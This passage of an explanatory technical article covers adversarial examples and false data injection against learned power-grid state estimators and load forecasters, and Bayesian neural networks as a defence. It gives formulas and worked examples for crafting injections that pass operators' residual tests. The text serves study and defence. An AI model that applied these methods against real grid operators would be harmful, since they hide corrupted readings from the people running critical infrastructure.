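# Adversarial examples against power-system state estimation and load forecasting, and Bayesian learning as a defence

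## State estimation, load forecasting and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where a change too faint to see can make a model mislabel an image. Since the late 2010s they have also studied them in electric power, where neural networks can perform two calculations that grid operators depend on. State estimation computes a grid's voltages from noisy meter readings. Load forecasting predicts how much electricity customers will use in the coming hours and days. An attacker who alters a few meter readings, or the temperatures in a weather feed, may be able to make either result very inaccurate. One family of proposed defences replaces the ordinary neural network with a Bayesian one, which averages predictions over many plausible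 settings of its weights and measures how much those predictions vary.

### What a control room measures

Operators in a transmission control room monitor their network through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Terminal units in power plants and substations record the voltage at a bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect), the power on a line, and the position of each breaker. A master station collects these values in a cycle that takes from a few seconds to several minutes, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that even a small or mid-sized transmission operator gathers thousands of readings every few seconds.

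Each of these readings carries some error, two of them can contradict each other, and some lines have no meter. Ordinary SCADA readings also leave out the voltage angle, which is how far the alternating voltage at one bus is ahead of that at another. The angle matters because real power flows along a line roughly in proportion to the difference in angle between its ends. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) uses this rule in a standard model of the electricity market. Phasor measurement units measure angles, but utilities have not put one at every bus. ISGAN's *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area* gives their reporting rate as 30 to 60 times a second, compared with once every four to six seconds for SCADA.

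The state of the network consists of the voltage magnitudes and angles at all buses. A program can calculate every flow, metered or not, from the state and the electrical properties of the lines. NERC oversees reliability standards for North American grids, and its guidance *Real-time Assessment* (2017) says the purpose of a state estimator is to provide a consistent base case for other programs. The main one is contingency analysis, which removes each line, transformer and generator from the model in turn and recalculates the flows to check whether its loss would overload something else. NERC requires an assessment of present and potential conditions at least every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues found that most utilities run one every five minutes, and for a large region a single run can cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

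A state estimate also depends on the model of the network. On 14 August 2003 a line in the Midwest was out of service, but the estimator at MISO, the region's reliability coordinator, still had it in service, so the solution did not fit the readings. An analyst corrected the line's status but forgot to switch the five-minute automatic runs back on. By the time colleagues noticed, a second line had tripped, and the model still showed it in service. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counts the estimator and the contingency analysis as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. No attacker had tampered with the data. Milder failures of this kind still happen, though none in 2024 cut off any customers. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counted ten losses of state estimation or contingency analysis that year, up from six the year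 before, mostly because of faulty models of neighbouring networks.

### Least squares and the residual test

Write $z$ for the list of $m$ meter readings and $x$ for the $n$ unknown magnitudes and angles. The standard model is

$$z = h(x) + e,$$

where $h$ stands for the power-flow equations, which give the readings a network in state $x$ would produce with perfect meters, and $e$ is the meters' error. Weighted least squares picks the state whose implied readings come closest to the actual ones:

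$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x J(x), \qquad J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error of meter $i$, so more precise meters get more weight. In an alternating-current network $h$ is nonlinear. The usual solution method, Gauss–Newton, starts from a guess, replaces $h$ with its tangent at that point, solves the resulting linear problem and repeats. With the linear approximation $h(x) = Hx$, a single step gives the estimate $\hat{x} = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wz$, where $W$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_i^2$.

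The same quantity $J$ is also used to check the readings. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the stated variances, $J(\hat{x})$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom (exactly in the linear case, approximately otherwise), because fitting $n$ unknowns to $m$ readings uses up $n$ degrees of freedom. *Adversarial False Data Injection Attack against Nonlinear AC State Estimation with ANN* (Liu and Shu, 2019) describes the usual test, in which the operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, looks up the threshold $\tau$ that clean data would exceed with that probability, and treats the readings as bad if $J(\hat{x}) > \tau$. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses the same rule. After an alarm, the procedure in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021)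 removes the reading with the largest normalised residual (its disagreement with the fit, divided by the standard deviation of that disagreement) and estimates the state again, repeating until the test passes. The operator may instead use the previous estimate.

Suppose three meters measure the same flow, each with a standard deviation of 2 MW, and they read 100, 101 and 108. Least squares gives the average, 103. The residuals are −3, −2 and 5, so $J = (9 + 4 + 25)/4 = 9.5$. Three readings and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, for which the threshold at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is 9.21, so the readings fail the test. Without the third meter, the estimate becomes 100.5 and $J$ drops to 0.125, which passes. But an equal error on all three meters would leave the residuals unchanged, so the test could not detect it.

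### Distribution networks and learned estimators

State estimation was developed for the high-voltage transmission grid, where meters outnumber unknowns. The distribution networks that carry power from substations to customers had less need for it until rooftop solar and controllable loads caused wide voltage swings and reverse power flows. Afrin and Ardakanian (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, explain why least squares performs poorly on these networks. They have few meters beyond the substation, so $m$ is smaller than $n$. Their lines are short, with unequal loads on the three phases and high resistance relative to reactance, which can make the matrices in the Gauss–Newton steps nearly impossible to invert. Most distribution utilities also have no usable electrical model of their own network, so they don't have $h$.

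*Learning-based State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Limited Real-Time Measurements* (De la Varga, Pineda and colleagues, 2023) points out that too few readings cannot determine a system's state, because several different states produce identical values at the available meters. Household smart meters do not make up for this shortage. They record energy over intervals of 15 minutes to an hour and report it hours or even days later, which is too late for real-time use according to *State and Topology Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems using Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

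Engineers therefore fill in the missing readings with estimates called pseudo-measurements. These come from standard load profiles, from forecasts, or from neural networks, which *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems* (2018) lists among several machine-learning sources. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) takes them from the past operating points whose live readings most resembled the present ones. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) puts the largest error at 2 per cent for a smart meter and up to 50 per cent for a pseudo-measurement. Because least squares weights each reading by the inverse square of its typical error, a pseudo-measurement at that extreme gets about one six-hundredth of the weight of a smart-meter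 reading of a load of the same size. Pseudo-measurements raise $m$ above $n$ but add very little to the residual test's power to expose a false reading.

A learned estimator is a function $f$, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to past or simulated pairs of readings and states. It maps live readings directly to an estimated state, $\hat{x} = f(z)$, without solving the equations. When several states fit the live readings, the estimate lies near the states paired with similar readings in the training data. Hybrid designs keep least squares and use a network only to supply the starting guess or the pseudo-measurements. The studies that Afrin and Ardakanian reviewed all found learned estimators superior to traditional ones.

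Much of that record comes from simulation. Liu and Shu had no real pairs of readings and states, so they generated 10,000 training cases for each of three standard test grids, with 9, 14 and 30 buses. Their networks estimated voltage angles to within 5 per cent in 96 to 99 per cent of test cases. They kept the residual test, which puts the estimated state back through $h$ and compares the result with the readings. This works with any estimator as long as the equations are known. However, the test's threshold assumes that $\hat{x}$ minimises $J$, and a network's output can at best equal that minimum. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, clean readings set off the alarm in 3 per cent of cases on the 14-bus grid, 5 per cent on the 30-bus grid and none on the 9-bus grid.

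Anderson and colleagues write that few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis have reached transmission control rooms, because the layout of the grid keeps changing and valid training data are hard to make. They do not discuss learned estimators, but the same problems apply to those too.

### Load forecasts, commitment and dispatch

In load forecasting, by contrast, operators have used neural networks for decades. McMenamin and Monforte (1998) reported in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* that utilities were beginning to use them to forecast the next day's hourly load. NYISO, which operates the New York grid, describes a system that combines a neural network with linear regressions. The system forecasts hourly load up to 168 hours ahead for each of eleven zones separately, then adds up the results. An outside vendor supplies data on temperature, wind speed,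 cloud cover and humidity. ISO New England combines a neural network with a comparison to similar past days, and has its first forecast for the current day and the next six ready by 05:30.

In the notation of Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, a load forecaster is a function

$$\hat{L}_{t+k} = f_\theta(X_{t-H}, \ldots, X_t).$$

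Each $X$ holds the load, the temperature, and weather and calendar indicators for one time step. $H$ sets how far back the inputs reach, and $k$ is the forecast horizon, typically an hour to a day in short-term forecasting. Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average absolute error on past data. The training data contain actual temperatures, but in daily use the model runs on temperature forecasts from an external service.

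The usual score is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|\hat{L}_t - L_t|}{L_t}.$$

Load forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. In an older study, Abdel-Aal trained models on five years of one utility's data and tested them on the sixth. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 1.14 per cent for the next hour and 2.67 per cent for the next day. On a system drawing 12,000 MW, an error of 2.67 per cent is about 320 MW. MAPE gives equal weight to forecasts that are too high and too low, although they affect the operator differently.

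Operators need the forecast because many plants cannot start at short notice. Large turbines and nuclear units have high start-up costs or long minimum running times, so somebody has to schedule them over days or even weeks, as LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities* explains. Unit commitment is the decision which plants to switch on in each hour. Economic dispatch is the choice of how much each running plant produces, at the lowest total cost that the limits of plants and lines allow. Ma (2024), in *Unit Commitment and Dispatch*, a training course for participants in the New England market, works through a case with three plants, all off at the start:

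- Plant X produces between 50 and 100 MW at $10 per megawatt-hour, plus $2,000 to start and run for the hour.
- Plant Y produces between 100 and 150 MW at $30, plus $1,000.
- Plant Z produces between 75 and 300 MW at $40, with no fixed cost.

| Load | Cheapest commitment | Dispatch | Cost for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | X | X at 100 MW | $3,000 |
| 101 MW | Y | Y at 101 MW | $4,030 |
| 170 MW | X and Z | X at 95 MW, Z at 75 MW | $5,950 |

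One extra megawatt changes which plant runs and raises the cost by a third. At 170 MW, plant X has to stay 5 MW below its limit because Z cannot run below 75 MW. If the forecast is 101 MW and the load turns out to be 100 MW, the operator has committed Y and pays $4,000 for an hour that should have cost $3,000. If the forecast is 100 MW and the load is 101 MW, X is already at its limit and another plant must start in a hurry. These numbers were chosen for teaching and place the load exactly where the cost jumps. In Ma's full-day example, 14 to 32 plants run on economic grounds in any one hour, and a single megawatt matters much less. The state estimate is used later in the same process, as an input to New England's dispatch program every five minutes.

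The forecasts in this chain are single numbers for each hour. ISO New England (2026) has since presented a prototype that adds probability bands to its seven-day forecast, based on simulated weather and past errors. ISO New England says the aim is to explain the forecast better, and does not promise greater accuracy.

### How an attacker computes an adversarial example

Training adjusts the weights of a model to lower its error on given inputs. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the inputs to raise the error. Write $u$ for the inputs (meter readings for a learned estimator, loads and temperatures for a load forecaster), $y$ for the right answer and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the measure of error. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

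$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f(u+\delta),\, y\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $\infty$ means that no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Other budgets limit how many inputs the attacker may change. Liu and Shu limit both the number of meters and the change to each one, since an attacker who has broken into a few substations can't alter readings across the whole grid. For images, $\varepsilon$ reflects how large a change a viewer would fail to notice, but for grid data it has to reflect how large a change the operator's checks would let through. For scale, a power meter's specification may allow an error of 2 per cent.

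The cheapest way to an approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method, which treats the model as linear near $u$ and moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{u} = u + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_u \mathcal{L}(f(u), y)\right).$$

A load forecast might rise by 5 MW for each degree added to any of the last 24 hourly temperatures. Independent errors of one degree, up or down at random, would mostly cancel and shift the forecast by about 25 MW. Raising all 24 temperatures by one degree would shift it by 120 MW. The difference comes from coordinating the errors, and it grows with the number of inputs.

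A neural network is only roughly linear, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(u^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_u \mathcal{L}(f(u^{(k)}), y)\right)\right).$$

If a step moves an input more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the operator $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to the edge of the budget. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, its steps are taken in the direction that increases the loss. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) note in *Attacking Bayes* that runs of 10, 20 or 40 steps are standard.

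Both formulas describe evasion attacks, which change the inputs of a model already in use. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the training data instead, so the trained model is faulty. The formulas also require the gradient, which the adversary can compute directly in a white-box attack because the model's parameters are known. In a black-box attack, the parameters are unknown. The adversary can either estimate the gradient by sending the model slightly different inputs and comparing its outputs, or train a surrogate model that imitates the target and compute the attack on the surrogate. The surrogate method often works because adversarial examples transfer, which means that an input that misleads one network tends to mislead others that do the same job, even if their architectures differ.

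The term "black-box" covers attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The attacker in Chen and colleagues knows which type of neural network the operator uses, and has either substitute training data or a limited number of queries. The attacker in Afrin and Ardakanian knows nothing about the model or the grid's wiring, but has historical readings and the matching states, which an outsider would struggle to get.

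Most of the theory of adversarial examples comes from classification, whereas state estimates and load forecasts are continuous. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it moves the input across a boundary between classes. A forecast has no such boundary, and almost any change in the inputs shifts it a little, so the attacker tries to make the shift as large as possible. Liu and Shu give this difference as one reason for not simply borrowing methods from image work. The "success rate" of an attack on a forecaster therefore depends on how large an error the researcher counts as a success, and rates from papers with different cut-offs are not comparable.

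The attacker must also choose a loss. With squared error, the gradient is $2(f(u)-y)\nabla_u f(u)$. Following it pushes the forecast further in the direction it is already wrong, and it vanishes where the forecast is exactly right. Chen and colleagues avoid this by leaving the true value $y$ out of the loss. Their attacker minimises $\gamma f(\tilde{u})$, with $\gamma = 1$ to push the forecast down and leave the operator short of plants, or $\gamma = -1$ to push it up and make the operator pay for idle ones. Liu and Shu attack a state estimator by maximising the largest change in any voltage angle, on condition that the altered readings still pass the residual test. They chose angles because voltage magnitudes normally stay within a tight range, so an error in them would stand out.

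### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights $\theta$. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, which states which weights are plausible before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, in which weights that explain the data well receive more probability. The prediction for a new input averages over the posterior:

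$$p(y \mid u, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid u, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

In practice a program draws some number of weight settings, runs the network with each and averages the outputs.

The spread of those outputs separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data themselves, such as customers' unpredictable habits, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. For a forecast with mean $f_\theta(u)$ and noise variance $\sigma_\theta^2(u)$ the total variance is the sum of the two:

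$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sigma_\theta^2(u)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\left[f_\theta(u)\right].$$

Suppose three sampled networks forecast 10,000, 10,100 and 10,200 MW, each with a noise standard deviation of 150 MW. The epistemic uncertainty has a standard deviation of 82 MW, and the total uncertainty 171 MW. For another input, the same networks forecast 9,000, 10,100 and 11,200 MW. The average is still 10,100 MW, but the epistemic standard deviation is now about 900 MW, so an operator could reasonably set that forecast aside. Proponents of Bayesian defences hope that adversarial inputs will raise epistemic uncertainty in this way because they are unlike the training data, but Feng and colleagues dispute that they do.

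Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, so every Bayesian neural network relies on an approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the weights by simulating a particle that rolls over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. Over a long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its probability, so the samples approach the exact posterior. However, Feng and colleagues put the method's practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters.

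Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It scales to large networks, but the result can be far from the true posterior if no member of the family resembles it.

Dropout sampling repeats a prediction many times, each time switching off a different random selection of the network's units, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It is a particularly simple form of variational inference and requires almost no change to a network that already uses dropout in training.

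## Theory: measurement errors that escape detection

The residual test checks only whether readings are consistent with each other, so false readings that are consistent pass it. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) worked out exactly which false readings are consistent in the linear model. They called an attack that uses such readings "false data injection", a term that now covers any deliberate alteration of meter readings to corrupt the estimated state.

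### Injections that leave the residual unchanged

Suppose an attacker adds a vector $a$ to the readings $z$. Weighted least squares then gives

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}W(z+a) = \hat{x} + (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wa.$$

If $a = Hc$ for some vector $c$, the matrices in the last term cancel and leave $c$. The estimate becomes $\hat{x}+c$, and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

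which is the old one. The statistic $J$ therefore keeps its value, however large $c$ is. The reason is that $Hc$ is the change the meters would show if the real state had moved by $c$. Power engineers had already developed methods for several bad readings that happen to support each other, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods begin with the same check on the residual.

For a small case, take a line between two buses with voltage angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in radians. Phasor measurement units read both angles, and a power meter reads the flow, scaled so that it equals $\theta_1-\theta_2$. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.005. Then

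$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (0.10,\ 0.04,\ 0.06).$$

These readings fit the state (0.10, 0.04) exactly, so $J = 0$. To raise the estimate of $\theta_1$ by 0.02, the attacker picks $c = (0.02, 0)$ and adds $Hc = (0.02, 0, 0.02)$ to the readings. The altered readings (0.12, 0.04, 0.08) fit the state (0.12, 0.04) exactly, so $J$ is still 0.

If the attacker adds 0.02 to the reading of $\theta_1$ alone, no state fits all three readings exactly. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly over them, which gives $J = 3 \times (0.02/3)^2 / 0.005^2 = 5.33$. With one degree of freedom, the threshold at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is 3.84, so the test raises an alarm. At a 1 per cent rate the threshold would be 6.63 and the same readings would pass.

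Even with the alarm, the operator can't tell which meter is wrong, because all three normalised residuals are the same size. Let $D$ be the smallest number of readings in which two different states can differ. *PSSE Redux* (2017), a review of state estimation methods, states that with noiseless meters the operator can detect any attack on up to $D-1$ meters, but can identify the altered meters only if there are at most $(D-1)/2$ of them. Here $D = 2$, so the operator can detect one false reading but can't identify it. If the flow meter fails, $D$ drops to 1 and a single false reading can move the estimate anywhere without an alarm.

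The test's tolerance for noise leaves some room for injections that do not fit exactly. In the notation used here, an altered set of readings is certain to pass if

$$\|W^{1/2}(a - Hc)\|_2 \le \sqrt{\tau} - \sqrt{J(\hat{x})}$$

for some $c$. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. In the small case, an attacker with access only to the reading of $\theta_1$ can add up to 0.017 before the 5 per cent test raises an alarm, and so shift the estimate of $\theta_1$ by 0.011. Better meters would shrink this margin, but they would do nothing against an exact injection.

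An attacker with access to $k$ of the $m$ meters must leave the other $m-k$ readings unchanged. This puts $m-k$ linear conditions on the $n$ entries of $c$, and if there are fewer conditions than entries, some nonzero $c$ meets them all. Any set of more than $m-n$ meters is therefore enough for an exact injection. An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because each reading depends on only a few buses. On a standard 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one chosen angle to a false value by altering ten meters' readings. When they picked 30 per cent of the meters at random, a hidden injection existed in about 60 per cent of trials on that system, but in only about 10 per cent on a 118-bus system.

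These simulations assume that the attacker knows $H$. Liu and colleagues call this a strong requirement, because $H$ changes whenever a line trips or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control center has the current version. Many of the meters are also inside protected substations, and an experienced operator might notice a problem even if the measurements passed the test.

### Nonlinear networks

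Real networks follow the nonlinear equations $h$. Jin, Lavaei and Johansson (2018), in *Power Grid AC-Based State Estimation*, call an attack stealthy if, with noiseless meters, $h(x) + a = h(x+c)$ for some nonzero $c$. With noise, the attacker can set $a = h(\hat{x}+c) - h(\hat{x})$. The altered readings then differ from $h(\hat{x}+c)$ by exactly as much as the original readings differed from $h(\hat{x})$. An estimator that minimises $J$ will find a fit at least that good, so the attack cannot raise $J$. Unlike $Hc$, this injection depends on the current state, which the attacker must know at least for the part of the network under attack.

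Jin and colleagues write that a test based on the full equations easily detects injections computed from the linear model. The small case suggests that this depends on the size of the injection. Real flow varies with the sine of the angle difference, so adding $Hc$ leaves a mismatch on the flow meter. For an angle shift of 0.02 radians, the mismatch is 0.00005, a hundredth of the meter's standard error. For a shift of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, it is 0.029, nearly six standard errors.

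Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection*, count buses without power injections among the physical features of a network that help the operator. At a bus with no generator or load, the flows must sum to zero. The operator knows this without a meter, so an attacker cannot falsify it and may have to extend the attack to neighbouring buses.

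Robust estimators give less weight to readings that fit badly, which works well against isolated errors. In a 14-bus simulation in *PSSE Redux*, inflating two readings by 20 per cent raised the average estimation error of least squares from 0.028 to 0.143, while a robust estimator's error was 0.039 with the same inflated readings. But robust estimators don't discount false readings that fit well, and the attacks that Jin and colleagues computed from the full equations passed the residual test even when the estimator was robust.

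### What training on readings cannot detect

The same argument applies to any method that uses only the present readings. Suppose the altered readings are exactly what the meters would show, noise included, if the grid were in another valid state $x'$. A residual test, a false-data detector (a classifier trained to label readings as normal or attacked) and a Bayesian neural network will each give the same output as for an unattacked grid in state $x'$. Any detector that flags every such attack must therefore also raise a false alarm every time the grid really is in that state.

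Bayes' rule shows what is left for training to learn:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid z)}{P(\text{honest}\mid z)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{p(z\mid \text{attack})}{p(z\mid \text{honest})}.$$

More data can improve a detector's estimate of the last ratio. But if an attacker imitates each state as often as it occurs naturally, the true ratio is 1 and the readings contain no evidence of the attack. A detector trained on past readings can still flag $x'$ if the grid has rarely been in such a state, because it has learned a prior, which is a distribution of how likely each state is before the meters are read. It will therefore also tend to flag a grid that is not under attack but that a storm has put in an unusual state.

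To expose an exact injection, the operator needs information from outside the present readings, such as a prior. *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* (2018) lists detection methods that use the statistics of the states or load forecasts. The forecasts help because a false state usually implies false loads. Liang, Sankar and Kosut simulated an attack on nonlinear state estimation in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System* (2015), and capped the apparent shift in load so that the operator would be less likely to notice it. A prior therefore limits the size of a hidden error but doesn't rule one out.

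Past readings can supply a similar check. The tracking methods in *PSSE Redux* predict the next state from earlier ones and correct the prediction with new readings. If $\theta_1$ normally changes by about 0.002 between scans, a jump of 0.02 stands out. But an attacker can reach the same error by adding 0.002 at each of ten scans, and no single step looks unusual.

Protecting meters is the only guarantee here, because it forces the corresponding entries of $a$ to be zero. If the protected readings alone determine the state, the only $c$ that leaves them unchanged is zero, so no exact injection exists. This takes at least $n$ protected meters. In the small case, protecting any two of the three meters is enough. If only the reading of $\theta_1$ is protected, the attacker can still falsify the readings of $\theta_2$ and the flow together.

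### What a learned model adds

A learned estimator still has this weakness. Given readings that fit $x+c$, an accurate estimator returns $x+c$, which is the correct estimate for those readings. A learned estimator also adds another weakness, because its output may change sharply in response to small changes in the readings that no real change of state would produce.

Let $g$ be the gradient of one output of the model with respect to its inputs. To first order, a change $\delta$ with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$ moves the output by

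$$|f(u+\delta) - f(u)| \approx |g^{\top}\delta| \le \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

The fast gradient sign method reaches this bound. The earlier load forecaster has 24 temperature inputs at 5 MW per degree, so the bound for one-degree errors is 120 MW, the same as in the coordinated attack. Random errors give about 25 MW. If half of the gradients were negative, a thermometer that read one degree high all day would cause no forecast error, but an attacker who matched the signs would still cause an error of 120 MW. An attacker who controls only six of the 24 inputs can cause an error of 30 MW.

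Least squares has gradients too, but the physics fixes them. In the small case its estimate of $\theta_1$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}z_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}z_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z_3$, so a budget of 0.005 on each reading moves it by at most 0.0067. Now suppose that engineers fit an estimator to noiseless data, in which $z_1 = z_2 + z_3$ always holds. The formula

$$\hat{\theta}_1 = z_1 + \lambda(z_1 - z_2 - z_3)$$

is then perfectly accurate for every value of $\lambda$, and training has no reason to prefer a small one. With $\lambda = 10$ the absolute gradients sum to 31, and the same budget moves the estimate by 0.155. Test data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

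Noise in the training data helps, and in this example it would bring $\lambda$ to the least-squares value of −1/3. Liu and Shu trained their networks on readings with independent errors of 0.67 per cent. But independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$ add about $\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$ to the mean squared error, so training penalises the sum of the squared gradients, whereas the attacker exploits the sum of their absolute values. Many small gradients add little to the training error but can together produce a large error under attack, as the load forecaster's 25 and 120 MW illustrate.

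An attack on a grid model usually has to satisfy more than a budget. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, stress that, unlike attacks on image classifiers, it must respect physical laws and get past the detectors that operators already use. For a learned estimator the main one is the residual test, which would catch the error of 0.155 in the example above. It is less strict than it is for least squares, however. Training lowers the average loss over past or simulated cases and then fixes the weights, and nothing makes the output minimise $J$ for each new set of readings. In the linear model, with $\hat{x}$ as the least-squares estimate,

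$$J(f(z)) = J(\hat{x}) + \left(f(z)-\hat{x}\right)^{\top}H^{\top}WH\left(f(z)-\hat{x}\right).$$

The learned estimate passes as long as the last term is no larger than $\tau - J(\hat{x})$. In the small case, its value for $\theta_1$ can be off by 0.008 and still pass the 5 per cent test on unaltered, noiseless readings, for which least squares is exact. If an attacker alters only the reading of $\theta_1$, the largest error that can pass is 0.011 with least squares and 0.014 with a learned estimator. Whether an attacker can produce the larger error depends on the fitted function.

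On a larger grid the slack can matter more, because some combinations of voltage angles barely affect the readings. Liu and Shu first trained their neural networks to minimise the average of $J$. On the 30-bus grid this left an error of 12 per cent in the voltage angles, which fell to 1.3 per cent once they also penalised the distance from the true state. Their neural networks also set off extra false alarms on the two larger grids, and an operator who raised the threshold to stop these alarms would give attackers still more slack.

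### Exact worst-case search

The first-order bound holds only for small changes. Suppose a forecast is $100 + 10\max(0, T-20)$ MW and the temperature $T$ is 19 degrees. The gradient is zero, so the bound predicts no effect, yet increasing $T$ by two degrees raises the forecast by 10 MW. Projected gradient descent would fail here too, because the gradient is zero at its starting point. The failure of a gradient attack therefore doesn't show that the model is robust.

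For networks made of piecewise linear units, a solver can search the whole budget exactly. The common unit of this kind, the rectified linear unit, turns its input $s$ into $y = \max(0, s)$. If $s$ lies between known bounds $s_{\min} \le 0$ and $s_{\max} \ge 0$, the following conditions describe the unit without approximation:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge s, \quad y \le s_{\max}\,r, \quad y \le s - s_{\min}(1-r), \quad r \in \{0,1\}.$$

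The constraints force $y = s$ when $r = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $r = 0$. Everything else in the network is linear, so finding the worst input within the budget becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the temperature example, the solver compares the highest forecast when $r = 0$, which is 100 MW, with the highest when $r = 1$, which is 110 MW.

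In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied this method to networks that classify a grid's operating points as safe or unsafe. Their program minimises the score of the current class minus that of the other class, over all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a given point. A positive minimum proves that no such input changes the classification. If the minimum is negative, the program returns an input that changes it, but the change may be correct, since the grid itself may become unsafe there. They therefore checked each such input with a conventional security calculation and counted it as an adversarial example only if the network had misclassified it.

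The results varied greatly between networks. On a 14-bus system, a network with 99.8 per cent accuracy wrongly reclassified one point from safe to unsafe when the inputs changed by 0.5 per cent. Only 15 of the 1,500 test points were safe, however, so a network that classified every point as unsafe would still have scored 99.0 per cent. On a 162-bus system with uncertain loads and wind power, accuracy was 90.5 per cent. Changing the inputs by 0.1 per cent was enough to produce an adversarial example for a further 4.2 per cent of test points, and changing them by 1 per cent was enough for 31.6 per cent.

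On a 9-bus system, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 adversarial examples to the training data and retrained the network. Accuracy rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent, and the share of test points with an adversarial example within a 10 per cent change fell from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent. The solver had proved that the original network classifies every operating point as safe as long as no input exceeds 32.7 per cent of its range. The true limit was 31.7 per cent, so the certified region included some unsafe points.

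Scale is the main difficulty. Each unit needs its own binary variable, so every added unit doubles the number of on-off patterns, and the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Tight bounds $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ help, as does setting most of the network's weights to zero. In the 2019 experiments, which ran on a laptop, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes for a network with four layers of 100 units. It took 22 seconds for a version with 80 per cent of the weights set to zero, which was about as accurate.

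Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis note that the same program can bound a numerical output, which would cover load forecasters and learned estimators. Researchers have since used mixed-integer programs to attack forecasters. For a learned estimator, the search should also count only inputs that pass the residual test. With the full power-flow equations, that condition is nonlinear, so the problem is no longer a mixed-integer linear program. A Bayesian neural network instead makes the program much larger. The average of 50 sampled networks is still piecewise linear, but with 400 units in each, the program needs 20,000 binary variables.

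## Simulated attacks on learned state estimators

A learned estimator can make larger errors than least squares without failing the residual test. Several research groups have trained estimators on standard test grids, which are small published network models, and attacked the estimators in simulation to find out how large an error an attacker could cause without being detected.

### Searching for the largest hidden error

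Liu and Shu gave their attacker full knowledge of the target: the electrical model of the grid, every weight of the neural network and the threshold $\tau$ of the residual test. Write $\hat{x}_a = f(z+a)$ for the estimate from the altered readings, and $\hat{\theta}_j$ for the estimated voltage angle at bus $j$. The attacker looks for the injection $a$ that solves

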